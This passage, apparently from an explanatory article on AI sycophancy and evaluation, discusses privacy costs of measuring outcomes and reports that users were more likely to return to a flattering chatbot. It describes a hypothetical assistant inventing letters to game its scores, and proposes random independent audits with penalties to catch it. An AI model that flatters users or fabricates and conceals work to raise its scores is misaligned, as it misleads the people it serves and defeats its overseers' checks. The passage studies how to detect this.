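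Privacy is another difficulty, because a company that wants to know whether its advice saved a marriage has to ask about the marriage. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. Those people may not be typical, since someone whose marriage ended may not want to answer a survey from the chatbot that advised her. The company could also lose users by making its chatbot less flattering. In the live-chat experiment, participants' stated likelihood of returning was 13 per cent higher with the flattering chatbot than with the critical one.

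Independent checks would deal with concealment more directly. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of combining many cheap evaluations based on partial evidence with a few expensive ones based on full evidence. Someone outside the company could pick one in twenty of Ruth's letters at random and phone the supposed writer. Under the scoring used for the 100 tasks, the assistant would then lose points on average by inventing letters if each discovered invention reduced its score by more than 19 points.

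The assistant would then do best to find real readers when it could, and to tell Ruth when it found none. Anyone who thinks the invented letters are better for her than no letters has a reason to oppose the checks.
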